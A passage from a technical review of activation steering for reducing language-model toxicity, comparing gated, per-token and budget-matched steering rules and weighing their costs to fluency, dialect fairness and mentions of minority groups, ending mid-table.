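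All these vectors should be compared at strengths that leave the continuations equally fluent and relevant to the prompt. Otherwise a vector may look more specific to toxicity just because it was applied more strongly.

The comparison should also include an effective written instruction. The instruction in the ActAdd study raised OPT's toxicity, so outperforming it showed little. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a stronger instruction. It tested several, ranging from a single sentence to a list of strict rules, and kept the one that gave the lowest toxicity on separate prompts while the text stayed coherent.

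## Does it help to steer only when the text turns toxic?

Even after a hateful prompt, many words in a continuation are harmless. Applying a steering vector at every token shifts the activations for those words too, and the shifts accumulate as the model builds on its own text. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the text by steering a random share of tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, perplexity and repetition rose with that share. Much of the steering was unnecessary on Llama 3.1 8B, where steering a random half of the tokens kept over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them.

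Selective methods try to do better than a coin flip. Some switch steering on or off for a whole input and others for each token. Some leave out individual dimensions, the single numbers that make up an activation, and some vary the strength. One formula covers most of them:

h′ = h − α g(h) (m ⊙ v)

As before, v is the toxic direction and α is the strength. The gate g(h) is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the current activation h. The mask m is a list of zeros and ones that switches dimensions off or on, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. If g and every entry of m equal 1, the formula gives ordinary steering.

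### Finding a toxicity feature

A gate needs a signal that the text is toxic, and a sparse autoencoder can supply one. Researchers train this network to rebuild an activation x from a long list of features f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero, so each activation becomes a sum of a few directions, each a column of W_dec. People can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

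*Breaking Bad Tokens* used existing autoencoders for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, with about 25,000 and 16,000 features per layer respectively. The researchers fed in a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms and noted which features were active on the most tokens. They then checked the features' descriptions by hand and dropped the irrelevant ones, which left three to eight per layer. Each remaining feature's value serves as the gate's signal, and its column of W_dec is the direction to subtract. This search finds features for crude words, so the gate could fail to trigger on polite contempt, and the vector could fail to reduce it.

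Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that toxicity will get a feature of its own. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, therefore built one in. They trained an autoencoder on Llama 3 8B with an extra term that ties one feature, h₀, to a toxicity label y:

Loss = reconstruction error + cross-entropy(sigmoid(h₀), y)

Each token was labeled with the toxicity score of the whole text, on the assumption that errors on harmless tokens would average out. While the model writes, software multiplies the feature h₀ by a chosen factor. With the strongest suppression, toxicity fell by about 15% on average and by up to 30% on highly toxic prompts, and benchmark scores barely changed. However, Perspective API supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the feature may partly reflect the API's errors.

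### Whole inputs or single tokens?

*Breaking Bad Tokens* compares three rules for when to steer. Constant steering subtracts the direction at every token. Per-input steering also subtracts it at every token, but only if at least one token in the text activates a toxic feature. Per-token steering subtracts it only at tokens that activate a toxic feature. The test used Detoxify to score 20-token continuations of prompts from the challenging subset.

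With constant steering, GPT-2's toxicity fell almost to zero at the highest strengths, but nearly all its output at those strengths was incoherent. Gemma's result is more useful because its fluency stayed roughly the same while its average toxicity fell to 0.11 at the highest strength. The researchers suggest that Gemma's larger size or its different type of autoencoder may explain this. Setting a toxic feature to zero, without pushing any further, lowered toxicity by only about 0.14 on GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 on Gemma.

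The selective rules kept GPT-2 much more fluent than constant steering did, but per-token steering left its toxicity 0.05 to 0.12 higher than per-input steering did. This is probably because a feature found with a list of swear words responds to a swear word the model has just read or written, when steering can affect only what follows. When the model has reached "those people are all" and is about to choose an insult, the feature may still be inactive. On Gemma, per-token steering at a late layer was the best of the selective rules and nearly matched constant steering, perhaps because late layers carry more information about the next word.

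The main benefit of per-input steering is that it leaves harmless inputs alone. These prompts can't be used to test that benefit, because most prompts in the challenging subset are toxic and the rule would switch steering on for most of them.

General knowledge tests also measured the damage poorly. At the highest steering strength, GPT-2 could no longer write a coherent sentence, yet its accuracy hardly changed on six of seven benchmarks and fell by about 6% on the other. These tests only require the model to choose among fixed answers, which is much less demanding than writing.

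A larger autoencoder made steering less effective. With 65,000 features instead of 16,000, Gemma's toxicity was 0.062 higher on average, because the broad toxicity feature had split into several narrower ones. Subtracting the sum of their directions reduced the gap to 0.01.

### Varying the strength and the dimensions

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* replaces the on-off switch with a sliding scale. At each layer, a simple classifier estimates how toxic the current activation looks:

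g(h) = σ(θ·h + b)

The researchers trained the gate on the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. In the two-number example from the previous section, steering at α = 1.5 moved a harmless activation from (0.2, 1) to (−1.3, 1). With a gate value of 0.1, that activation moves only to (0.05, 1). A toxic activation of (2, 1) with a gate value of 0.9 still gets 90% of the full shift, which moves it to (0.65, 1).

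The gate works with various steering methods. The table shows toxicity on the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity prompts at the steering strength that lowered it most without raising perplexity by more than 5% or reducing accuracy on the MMLU exam by more than 3%. CAST is an earlier method that switches steering on or off for a whole continuation, and LinEAS learns a separate stretch and shift for each dimension.

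| Method | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Difference of means | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means, scaled | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS, scaled | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

Scaling lowered toxicity in every case. On Qwen2.5 7B, the scaled and unscaled difference of means had almost the same perplexity (11.0 and 11.1, against 10.7 unsteered) and the same MMLU accuracy (about 73%, against 74% unsteered).

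Fereidouni and colleagues add a mask for individual dimensions, using two checks. A fixed check keeps a dimension only if its values separate toxic from non-toxic text far better than chance. With 700 texts of each kind, for example, its AUC has to be below about 0.39 or above 0.61. The second check runs at every token. It fits one bell curve to the dimension's values on toxic text and another to its values on non-toxic text, and steers the dimension only if

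p(current value | toxic) > p(current value | non-toxic)

Suppose the toxic values average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the non-toxic ones average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A value of 1.5 is about 70 times more likely under the toxic curve, so the method steers it. It leaves a value of 0.3 unchanged. But the rule can fail on extreme values. A value of −2 is far from the toxic average, but it is still more likely under the toxic curve because that curve is wider, so the method would make it even more extreme.

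These results use the same limits on perplexity and on the MMLU measure, here the average probability of the correct answer:

| Method | Gemma 3 4B: toxic fraction | Perplexity | MMLU | Qwen3 1.7B: toxic fraction | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6.52% | 16.06 | 0.586 | 6.42% | 13.43 | 0.539 |
| Scaled steering | 3.52% | 15.76 | 0.573 | 4.06% | 13.80 | 0.545 |
| With the fixed check | 2.06% | 16.34 | 0.571 | 3.18% | 14.01 | 0.544 |
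| With the per-token check | 1.26% | 15.29 | 0.572 | 1.86% | 14.08 | 0.540 |
| With both | 0.48% | 16.54 | 0.569 | 2.32% | 14.07 | 0.538 |

The per-token check reduced toxicity more than the fixed one on both models. Adding the fixed check to the per-token one helped on Gemma but not on Qwen, so the case for using both is weaker than Gemma's 0.48% alone suggests.

### Giving every rule the same budget

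Comparing steering with and without a gate can't show whether the gate picks the right tokens. A gated model receives less steering, so it should be more fluent even if the gate picks tokens at random. If the researcher also raises the steering strength to compensate, the comparison can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the added strength.

*Right Token, Right Time*, a later study by the group behind the coin-flip experiment, separates them. For each model, every rule uses the same direction, layer, strength, sampling settings and corrections to keep activations in their normal range. Every rule may also steer the same share of tokens, called its budget. Steering one token changes how toxic the next ones look, so the researchers tuned each rule to its budget with steering switched on, using separate prompts. On the test prompts, the actual shares stayed within 4 percentage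 points of the target.

The direction combines the ten autoencoder features that differ most between 200 highly toxic texts and 200 neutral ones. Let u be this direction reversed, so that a higher value of h·u means less toxic. The gate rule steers a token if

h·u ≤ τ

and the budget determines the threshold τ. This spends the budget on the tokens that look most toxic at that moment.

The feedback rule also takes recent tokens into account. It converts h·u to a standard scale, ŝ, and measures how far the current token falls short of a target s\*:

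e = s\* − ŝ

ē = (1 − β) ē_previous + βe

Chance of steering = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

Here ē is a running average of the shortfall, and p₀ adjusts the rule to its budget. The study used β = 0.2, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.2, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens. If p₀ is 0 and a token falls short by 0.5 after a stretch on target, the chance of steering it is 52%. If the text has been falling short by 0.5 for a while, the chance is 60%. The researchers prove that, for a certain range of settings, this loop settles down instead of swinging back and forth. The proof assumes that each push shifts the next token's ŝ by a fixed average amount.

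They compared these rules with random choice, with two rules that steer where the model is uncertain about its next word, and with one that steers where the autoencoder reproduces the activation accurately. At equal budgets, the gate and feedback rules changed the text most on both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The margin was largest at small budgets, where their effect was two to three times that of the random and uncertainty rules. In a separate test on Gemma, with half the tokens steered, random choice lowered the toxicity score by 0.12 and the feedback rule lowered it by 0.24. The feedback rule without its memory lowered the score by 0.21, so most of the gain came from using the current token.

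### The cost on ordinary instructions

The researchers also had Gemma answer 200 ordinary instructions while they steered it away from toxicity. Two language models judged each steered answer against the unsteered model's answer. A win rate above 50% means the judge preferred the steered answers overall.

| Tokens steered | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5-mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
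| None | 23.0 | – | – |
| All | 41.2 | 43.2% | 44.9% |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 50.1% | 52.3% |
| Half, where the model is uncertain | 28.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Half, by the gate rule | 24.5 | 57.1% | 56.4% |
| Half, by the feedback rule | 23.9 | 56.2% | 55.6% |

Steering every token nearly doubled perplexity, while the gate rule raised it by only 1.5. Llama showed the same pattern, with a perplexity of 21.4 unsteered, 36.9 with every token steered and 22.8 with the gate rule at half. With 200 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points. So the win-rate gap between steering every token and using the gate rule is probably real, but the gap between the gate and feedback rules could easily be due to chance.

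It is less clear why judges preferred steered answers to unsteered ones, since answers to ordinary instructions contain little toxicity to remove. The judges were told to ignore tone and safety unless they affected helpfulness. Gemma 2 2B is a base model, and steering it away from the style of crude web text may make it answer more like an assistant.

The gate rule and random choice may also have steered different shares of tokens on the ordinary instructions. The reported shares cover only the toxicity and emotion prompts. A threshold set on toxic prompts could leave most tokens of a harmless answer unsteered, while random choice would still steer half of them. That would be an advantage in practice, but some of the gate rule's better fluency would then come from steering fewer tokens rather than from choosing them better.

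Holding direction, strength and budget fixed rules out the simplest alternative explanations for the toxicity results, but the scores still depend on a single RoBERTa classifier. In one printed example, the prompt crudely complains about the decline of a gaming community. The unsteered continuation calls the newcomers stupid and swears at them. The continuation with the gate rule has no swearing but keeps much of the contempt, describing the newcomers as looking for attention and validation.

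The study tested two base models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters, on plain text without a chat template. A gate may seldom trigger steering in a chat model that already answers hateful text politely. The toxicity test used a temperature of 0.1, so the results may also differ at higher temperatures, where word choice is more random.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate can miss toxic text and leave it unsteered, or mistake harmless text for toxic and alter it. The classifiers in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* correctly classified 76% to 80% of 600 comments held out from training, half of them toxic. Suppose that in ordinary use only 50 of 1,000 passages are toxic, and that a gate with a fixed cut-off is right 78% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 39 toxic passages and miss 11, but it would also steer 209 harmless ones. More than four-fifths of the passages it steered would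 be harmless, though steering everything would alter all 950 harmless passages.

Making the gate stricter reduces false alarms but increases misses. On Gemma 2 2B, CAST's condition was so strict that it rarely triggered steering. Perplexity hardly changed, and toxicity fell only from 18.5% to 14.1%. Stronger steering couldn't help much, because most toxic continuations weren't steered. Fereidouni and colleagues assume in their per-token check that toxic and non-toxic text are equally likely, and they suggest that a developer who expects mostly harmless text could lower the assumed share of toxic text. A per-token gate can also recover from a miss later in the same continuation, unlike a gate that decides once for the whole text.

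Gates are also imperfect at locating the toxic words within a passage. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* compared its gate with human markings of the toxic words in 2,000 comments. Given one toxic and one harmless token from toxic comments, the gate scored the toxic one higher 70% to 76% of the time, against 50% by chance. Some of the steering therefore falls on the harmless words around an insult.

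False alarms are unlikely to affect all writers equally. This gate was trained on sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, which uses Perspective API's scores to label text as toxic, and the API overestimates the toxicity of African American English. A gate trained on such labels may learn to treat the dialect as a sign of toxicity. Gates built from lists of slurs may also flag a reclaimed word in a friendly message. The model would then change its tone or avoid the writer's own words, although nobody had been abusive.

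Questions about abusive language can also trigger the gate. *Breaking Bad Tokens* tested a steered chat version of Gemma with questions about the history of a swear word and the harm that slurs do. The model still gave informed answers, but it censored or garbled some mentions of the words. The paper describes this as ideal, but it would probably be a problem for a moderator who needs to know exactly which word a comment contained.

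A toxicity test on hateful prompts won't reveal these false alarms, because altering harmless text rarely raises the toxicity score and may lower it. A developer can look for them by running the gate on harmless posts in several dialects, including posts with reclaimed words, and comparing how many tokens it steers in each with how many it steers in similar posts in standard English. People must confirm that the posts are harmless, but the comparison doesn't require a toxicity classifier.

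## What is lost when the toxicity score falls?

A language model can get a lower toxicity score by avoiding certain subjects and ways of speaking, even harmless ones. Two studies from 2021 measured this loss. They are still the most direct evidence, although their models are small and old by current standards and neither study tested a steering vector.

### High scores become less reliable

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) compared three ways to reduce toxicity, using a base model with 1.4 billion parameters. A training filter removed web documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The strictest threshold, 0.05, kept 22% of the documents. An output filter drew up to four continuations and stopped at the first one that a separate classifier scored below 0.01. If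 none passed, it returned the one with the lowest score. The third method, PPLM, changes the model's activations before each word.

These are the toxicity probabilities with 25 continuations per prompt:

| Version of the model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
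| Strictest training filter and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three methods | 0.08 | 0.01 |

With scores this low, Welbl and colleagues doubted that further improvements would mean much, so they turned to human raters. For each version of the model, at least three people judged whether each of 300 continuations added to the toxicity of its prompt. On average, the raters also found the detoxified models less toxic, and their ranking of the versions largely matched the classifier's.

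Among continuations that the Perspective classifier scored above 0.75 for toxicity, the share that people considered toxic fell as the interventions got stronger. With the strongest interventions, most of these high scores were false positives, including a 0.90 for a description of a Belgian-style ale. The evidence is limited for the model that combined all three methods, because it produced only three continuations in this range.

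The classifier need not have become any less accurate for this to happen. With a and b again as the shares of toxic and harmless texts that it flags, and π as the share of all texts that is toxic,

Share of flagged texts that are toxic = aπ / (aπ + b(1 − π))

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. When 10% of all texts are toxic, 90% of the flagged texts are toxic. If an intervention lowers the share of toxic texts to 0.5%, only 29% of the flagged texts are toxic. A developer who keeps pushing the score down from there will mostly be removing harmless text.

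Much of that text may be about minorities. Of the unmodified model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% for the model trained with the strictest filter. One of the researchers read 50 such continuations and judged about a third toxic, a third harmless and a third unclear.

### What the filtered model predicted less well

Raters found the detoxified models' text almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt as before. Detoxification did more harm to the models' predictions of existing text, as measured by perplexity. The strictest training filter left the model slightly worse at predicting web text than a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. Perplexity, calculated from the paper's loss figures, rose about 2.5-fold on the most toxic documents, which a developer would want, but also rose 19% on the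 least toxic ones.

The filtered model's activations also became less useful for detecting abuse. A toxicity classifier built on them had an F1 of 0.73, down from 0.78.

Filtering worsened the model's predictions of text about some groups more than others. Welbl and colleagues measured how well each model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actors and about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. The unmodified model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for sentences about women. Among the four ethnic groups, the unmodified model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, but filtering worsened those predictions the most.

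They also used tweets in African American English and in what researchers call White-aligned English, language statistically associated with white users. The unmodified model's perplexity was about twice as high on the African American English tweets, and filtering widened the gap.

Low thresholds may make this worse. A filter set at 0.05 discards many documents whose classification is uncertain, and Jigsaw aimed its bias corrections at higher scores.

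A small change in perplexity doesn't prove that a method is fair, as a short calculation about output filters shows. Let p(x) be the model's probability of writing text x, and let the filter accept x with probability c(x), which is never below some small ε. The filtered model then writes x with probability

p(x)c(x) / Z ≥ εp(x)

because Z, the overall acceptance rate, is at most 1. For a text of n tokens, the logarithm of perplexity can therefore rise by at most −ln(ε)/n. If ε is one in 100 million and the text has 200 tokens, perplexity rises by no more than 10%. Such a filter could reject practically every text about actresses, and perplexity would barely register it.

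### Larger gaps at greater strength

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium: further training on non-toxic text, PPLM, an output filter, and GeDi, which adjusts word probabilities with a second, smaller model trained on toxicity data.

One study measured the cost by calculating perplexity on harmless tweets in African American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and 1,000 harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM raised perplexity 2.1-fold on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on the tweets that mentioned minorities. The other methods that could be tested this way also raised perplexity more on tweets in African American English and tweets that mentioned minorities than on White-aligned tweets.

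The gap between GPT-2's perplexity on African American English and on White-aligned English grew with the strength of the GeDi intervention. Perplexity was about three times as high on African American English without GeDi, and almost 400 times as high with GeDi at high strength. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite. Perplexity exaggerates such differences because it is an exponential measure.

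Human ratings are easier to interpret. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in African American English and 50 in White-aligned English, had the detoxified models write 30 more tokens, and asked crowd workers to compare each result with plain GPT-2's. Every method reduced toxicity, but continuations of the African American English prompts scored worse on topic, fluency and style than those of the White-aligned prompts. Raters preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often when the prompt was in African American English as when it was in White-aligned English.

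Fifty prompts per dialect is a small sample. The researchers also trained the methods on comments from news sites and tested them on tweets, so some of the overall drop in quality comes from the change in text. The mismatch could also explain part of the gap between dialects if, as seems likely, news comments contain less African American English than tweets do.

### How labels teach a method to avoid words

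Xu and colleagues trace the gap to the toxicity labels. Raters who don't know African American English often mark harmless sentences in it as toxic. The names of minority groups also appear unusually often in toxic comments, a pattern that also biased Perspective API.

Suppose the word "gay" appears in 1% of harmless comments and 5% of toxic ones. A method that learns only these frequencies will treat the word as raising the odds of toxicity fivefold. If the method divides a word's probability by this ratio raised to the power α, which sets the method's strength, as DExperts roughly does, "gay" becomes 5 times less likely at α = 1 and 25 times less likely at α = 2, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. The word gets the same penalty in a wedding announcement as in an insult.

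Classifiers still learn this shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) examined two kinds of classifier trained on Civil Comments, the dataset Xu and colleagues also used. In a causal test on one of them, terms for sexual orientation shifted the toxicity prediction by about 49 points and mentions of race by about 46, compared with about 67 for words such as "idiot".

### Does steering share the problem?

Steering a model away from toxicity probably also steers it away from dialect and the names of groups, because steering vectors are derived from toxicity labels and can pick up these features along with abuse. When the training set is small, which features they pick up depends partly on chance. *LinEAS* (2025) fits its steering to 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences. If three of the toxic sentences happened to mention the same religion, that religion would appear in nearly a tenth of the toxic set.

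Like steering, PPLM works on activations, so its uneven effect on GPT-2 is indirect evidence that steering may have similar problems. The identity-attack vector in *DAPI* also raises this concern, because it lay closest to neutral names for gay and lesbian people.

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly measure how toxicity steering changes a model's fit to African American English or to harmless text about minorities. *One Vector or Many?* acknowledges the risk of such changes but says it didn't measure them. Fereidouni and colleagues measured side effects on Wikipedia text and the MMLU exam, but not on dialect.

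The nearest current work steers in the opposite direction, toward African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. For all six, a continuation in standard American English was more predictable than one in African American English, even after text in that dialect. The study then added a "dialect direction", the average difference between activations on the African American English and standard English versions of a tweet. With this addition, models given African American English text and a choice between continuations in each dialect chose African American English 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Perplexity on standard English rose by less than 5% for five models and by 19% for the sixth.

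This makes the missing test fairly easy to run, because the paper comes with 17,479 tweets in both dialects. Let L be the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The extra cost of toxicity steering for the dialect is then

[L_steered − L_unsteered] on African American English − [L_steered − L_unsteered] on standard English

Subtracting the unsteered results matters because the models already favour standard English.

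Researchers could also compare the toxicity vector v with a vector d that points from standard English towards African American English. If v·d is positive, subtracting v pushes the text towards standard English. With d scaled to length 1, they could subtract v − (v·d)d instead and check whether toxicity still falls as much. Native speakers would still need to read the output, since perplexity can change little even when the model's writing changes a lot.

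### Effects on other behaviour

Steering can also change behaviour that has nothing obvious to do with toxicity. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three chat models and tested them on 18 datasets. The steering was meant to stop refusals, reduce invented facts or reduce bias. They measured side effects with

Entanglement = √( (1/m) Σ_d (y_d,steered − y_d)² )

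where y_d is the score on dataset d and m is the number of datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling out.

The experiments did not steer the toxicity of continuations. The closest one steered against bias, and measured bias partly by whether a model agreed with ToxiGen's toxic statements about minorities. The steering closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score. It also changed how often Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B gave answers that conflicted with the facts or with their source text. When a gate controlled the steering on Qwen, reducing stereotyped answers could make the model agree with more toxic statements.

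Across all targets, the largest side effects were on social behaviour, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgments. These effects exceeded 10 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and were about 5 points on the other two models. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2 points. If toxicity steering behaves similarly, a stable MMLU score is weak evidence about how a model treats its users.

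In the most relevant study of a practical task, *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 open models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The unsteered summaries contained almost no toxicity, so the study mainly shows what happens when a steering vector adds toxicity. On Llama 8B, toxicity rose only at steering strengths of 2 or more, but summary quality already fell sharply at strengths above 1.

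On Qwen 32B, the toxicity vector also made summaries more negative in mood, but steering mood didn't change toxicity. Subtracting a toxicity vector might therefore make a summary more cheerful than its source, although these results don't establish that. At strengths beyond 2 in either direction, summaries began to include false facts that fit the property being steered, and eventually repeated the same words. This happened more with mood than with reading difficulty, and less in larger models. Written instructions hardly affected quality and, on the larger models, controlled the text about as well as steering did.

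### Changed subjects, false cheer and missing quotations

A model can avoid toxicity by writing about something else. In one of Welbl and colleagues' examples, the prompt is about what will happen to "the 99%". In the unmodified model's continuation, which scores 0.71 for toxicity, they will be the losers. In the strictly filtered model's continuation, which scores 0.08, they will be able to get the Apple Watch, and the text moves on to Apple's developer conference, dropping the complaint about inequality.

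Forced cheerfulness is a similar failure. A model steered towards affection, like the GPT-2 that wrote about endless love whatever the topic, might respond to an account of harassment with endearments and still get a low toxicity score. A researcher can detect changes of subject by measuring relevance to the prompt, but a falsely cheerful continuation can stay on topic, so people have to judge whether the tone fits.

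The loss is most serious for people whose work involves hateful text. A moderator may need the exact slur in a post to decide which rule it breaks. A historian translating a propaganda pamphlet needs to keep its contempt, because a softened version misrepresents the source. Someone summarising a threatening thread for the police needs the model to include the threat and not invent reassuring details. In each case the unhelpful answer would probably get the lower toxicity score, since classifiers often treat quoted abuse as abuse.

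Human ratings don't automatically solve this. Welbl and colleagues' raters were unsure whether quoting toxic text counted as toxic, even when the writer quoted it to disagree. They were also unsure about neutral reports of war and crime. Instructions for raters therefore have to explain what the text is for.

A better test would give the steered and unsteered models the same hateful posts and the kinds of tasks that moderators and historians do. The researcher would count how often each version copies a phrase exactly, identifies the group under attack, translates an insult without softening it and applies a written policy correctly. Steering has one advantage over filtered training data because a developer can switch it off for these tasks, though someone who uses the model through a service usually can't.

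### When is the loss acceptable?

Some of the loss is intended. A model that has become worse at predicting abuse has a higher perplexity on abusive text, and few developers would object to that. Welbl and colleagues also accept the loss of reclaimed slurs, which members of a group can use safely among themselves. They argue that a language model belongs to no such group, so its output shouldn't contain these words. They add that this would be the wrong choice for some applications, and writing dialogue for a novel seems to be one. *Breaking Bad Tokens* is more cautious about removing swearing and recommends human review so that raters' biases don't lead developers to remove harmless profanity.

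This argument covers the words a model writes, but it doesn't justify a model that understands some users less well or refuses to discuss their religion. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could talk about Christianity but not Islam. They also point out that speakers of African American English may have to switch dialect to get good results.

Minorities are frequent targets of abuse, so they may gain more than others from a less toxic model. Welbl and colleagues had language models continue tweets and found that, with the strictest training filter, human-rated toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for tweets in African American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned tweets. With only 100 continuations per group, the difference between the dialects could easily be due to chance.

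To weigh gains against losses, a developer would have to count both in the same setting. Suppose a service produces 10,000 replies, 10 of them abusive, and steering prevents 8 of those. If it also spoils 1% of the harmless replies, that is about 12 spoiled replies for each abusive one prevented. If it spoils 4% of the harmless replies to people who write in African American English, and abuse is equally common there, that is about 50 spoiled replies for each abusive one prevented. To see such differences, the developer would have to count separately by dialect and topic, because they don't show in the overall average.

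The developer would also need to know how bad each outcome is, since a clumsy sentence matters less than a mistranslated threat. Users won't all rate the outcomes the same way. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) compares methods that adjust how sensitive a model is to toxicity based on individual preferences. The best method differed between racial groups, though some groups were small and the study inferred preferences from automatic toxicity scores.

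People would have to do much of this counting, and in Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of raters said their work affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text.

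## What does a lower score say about a deployed model?

Suppose a paper reports that steering cut a model's toxic fraction on hateful prompts from 40% to 10%. A company that wants to use the steered model in a product cares about its effect on people. To get there from the paper's result, the company has to reason in steps:

1. The classifier's scores fell on the prompts in the test.
2. People would also find the new continuations less toxic.
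3. The same would happen with other hateful text, including veiled hate and text in other languages.
4. The same would happen in real use, where most messages aren't hateful.
5. The model would therefore do less harm.

The test measures only the first of these steps. A reader who is 80% confident of each of the four later steps, given the ones before it, should be only 41% confident of the last (0.8⁴).

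### Do people find the text less toxic?

Welbl and colleagues' raters broadly agreed with the classifier about which models were less toxic. The human test in *CausalDetox* is more recent but provides much weaker evidence. Raters judged 24.0% of Llama 3 8B's continuations toxic without steering and 18.4% with it, a difference of about three continuations in 60, which could easily be due to chance.

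The two raters were also co-authors of the paper. The rating was blind, but the examples in their instructions closely resemble outputs printed in the paper to illustrate its method, which may have helped them recognise steered text. Each rater gave each continuation a 0 or a 1, so the average of all 120 ratings has to be a multiple of 1/120. Neither 0.184 nor the 0.203 reported for a rival method fits, so some ratings must have been dropped or combined in a way the paper doesn't describe.

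An older experiment shows that text can become less toxic and harder to classify at the same time. While building a dataset of veiled hate, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, gave GPT-3 lists of hateful example statements to continue. The classifier HateBERT influenced the choice of each word through

Score = 0.5 log P_GPT-3(next word) + 0.5 log P_HateBERT(text is harmless)

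This is close to what a classifier-guided detoxification method does. People did find the guided sentences less toxic, rating them 2.97 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.75 for unguided sentences. But HateBERT misjudged 26.4% of the guided sentences, up from 16.8% of the unguided ones. Both error rates include harmless prompts, for which the researchers pushed the text towards the toxic label instead. A test scored by HateBERT would probably have overstated the improvement.

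### Veiled hate

ToxiGen contains 274,186 statements about 13 groups, half meant to be hateful and half meant to be harmless. About 98% contain no slurs or swear words. For each group, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected 20 to 50 harmless sentences from news articles and blogs, and a similar number of veiled attacks from hate forums and Reddit. They then gave GPT-3 lists of one kind or the other to generate more sentences of that kind.

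Each statement's label comes from the examples given to GPT-3, and people don't always agree with that label. In a check of 62 hateful lists, people found 67.7% of GPT-3's ordinary continuations toxic, so part of the "hateful" half is harmless to most readers.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, the replication study from May 2026, tested DExperts on RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. DExperts favours words that are more probable under a non-toxic model than under a toxic one. On RealToxicityPrompts, it raised the share of GPT-2 Small's outputs with a toxicity score below 0.5 from 95.8% to 100%, but increased the time per output from 0.2 seconds to about 2. On ToxiGen, 98.5% of outputs with DExperts scored below 0.5, and the paper concludes that the method is less robust against veiled hate.

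The experiment can't show how much toxicity DExperts removed on ToxiGen, because the researchers didn't run the unmodified model there. DExperts may have removed most of the toxicity or none of it. The researchers also describe the whole dataset as hateful, although half is harmless by design, and they let the model write 30 tokens instead of 20. The extra length largely explains why outputs on ToxiGen took 3.2 seconds. DExperts does the same calculation for every token, contrary to the researchers' suggestion that it works harder on difficult prompts, so 50% more tokens would take about 3 seconds.

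The perfect score on RealToxicityPrompts is partly due to easy prompts, since nearly all the outputs were already below the threshold. In Saglam and Kalogerias's test, DExperts did far worse on the challenging subset.

The scorer is a bigger problem, because the replication used only Perspective API, which missed about three-quarters of ToxiGen's hateful statements in *Lost in Moderation*. If it missed the same share of hateful outputs here and flagged nothing by mistake, about 6% of the outputs would be hateful, compared with the 1.5% it flagged. The true figure could be higher or lower, because GPT-2's outputs differ from ToxiGen's statements, but 98.5% is a poor measure of how much veiled hate the model wrote.

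*CausalDetox* builds its steering vectors from veiled hate. Another model, Vicuna-13B, wrote one polite and one toxic paraphrase of each sentence from ToxiGen and from Implicit Hate, a collection of posts by people. These pairs make up ParaTox. Both paraphrases keep the sentence's topic and usually the group it mentions, so a vector made from their difference should contain less information about either.

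The method steers attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. It looks for heads that are both necessary and sufficient for toxicity, meaning that the text would be toxic with the head in one state and harmless with it in another. Nobody can observe both cases for the same text, so the method estimates a lower bound from recorded activations. It then changes the output z of each chosen head to

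z′ = z + ασv

where v is the average difference between polite and toxic paraphrases, σ is the spread of the head's activations along v, and α is the strength. On Llama 3 8B, this affects 36 of about 1,000 heads. The table shows average Detoxify scores before and after steering. ParaDetox, the third dataset, consists of openly toxic sentences.

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | ParaDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
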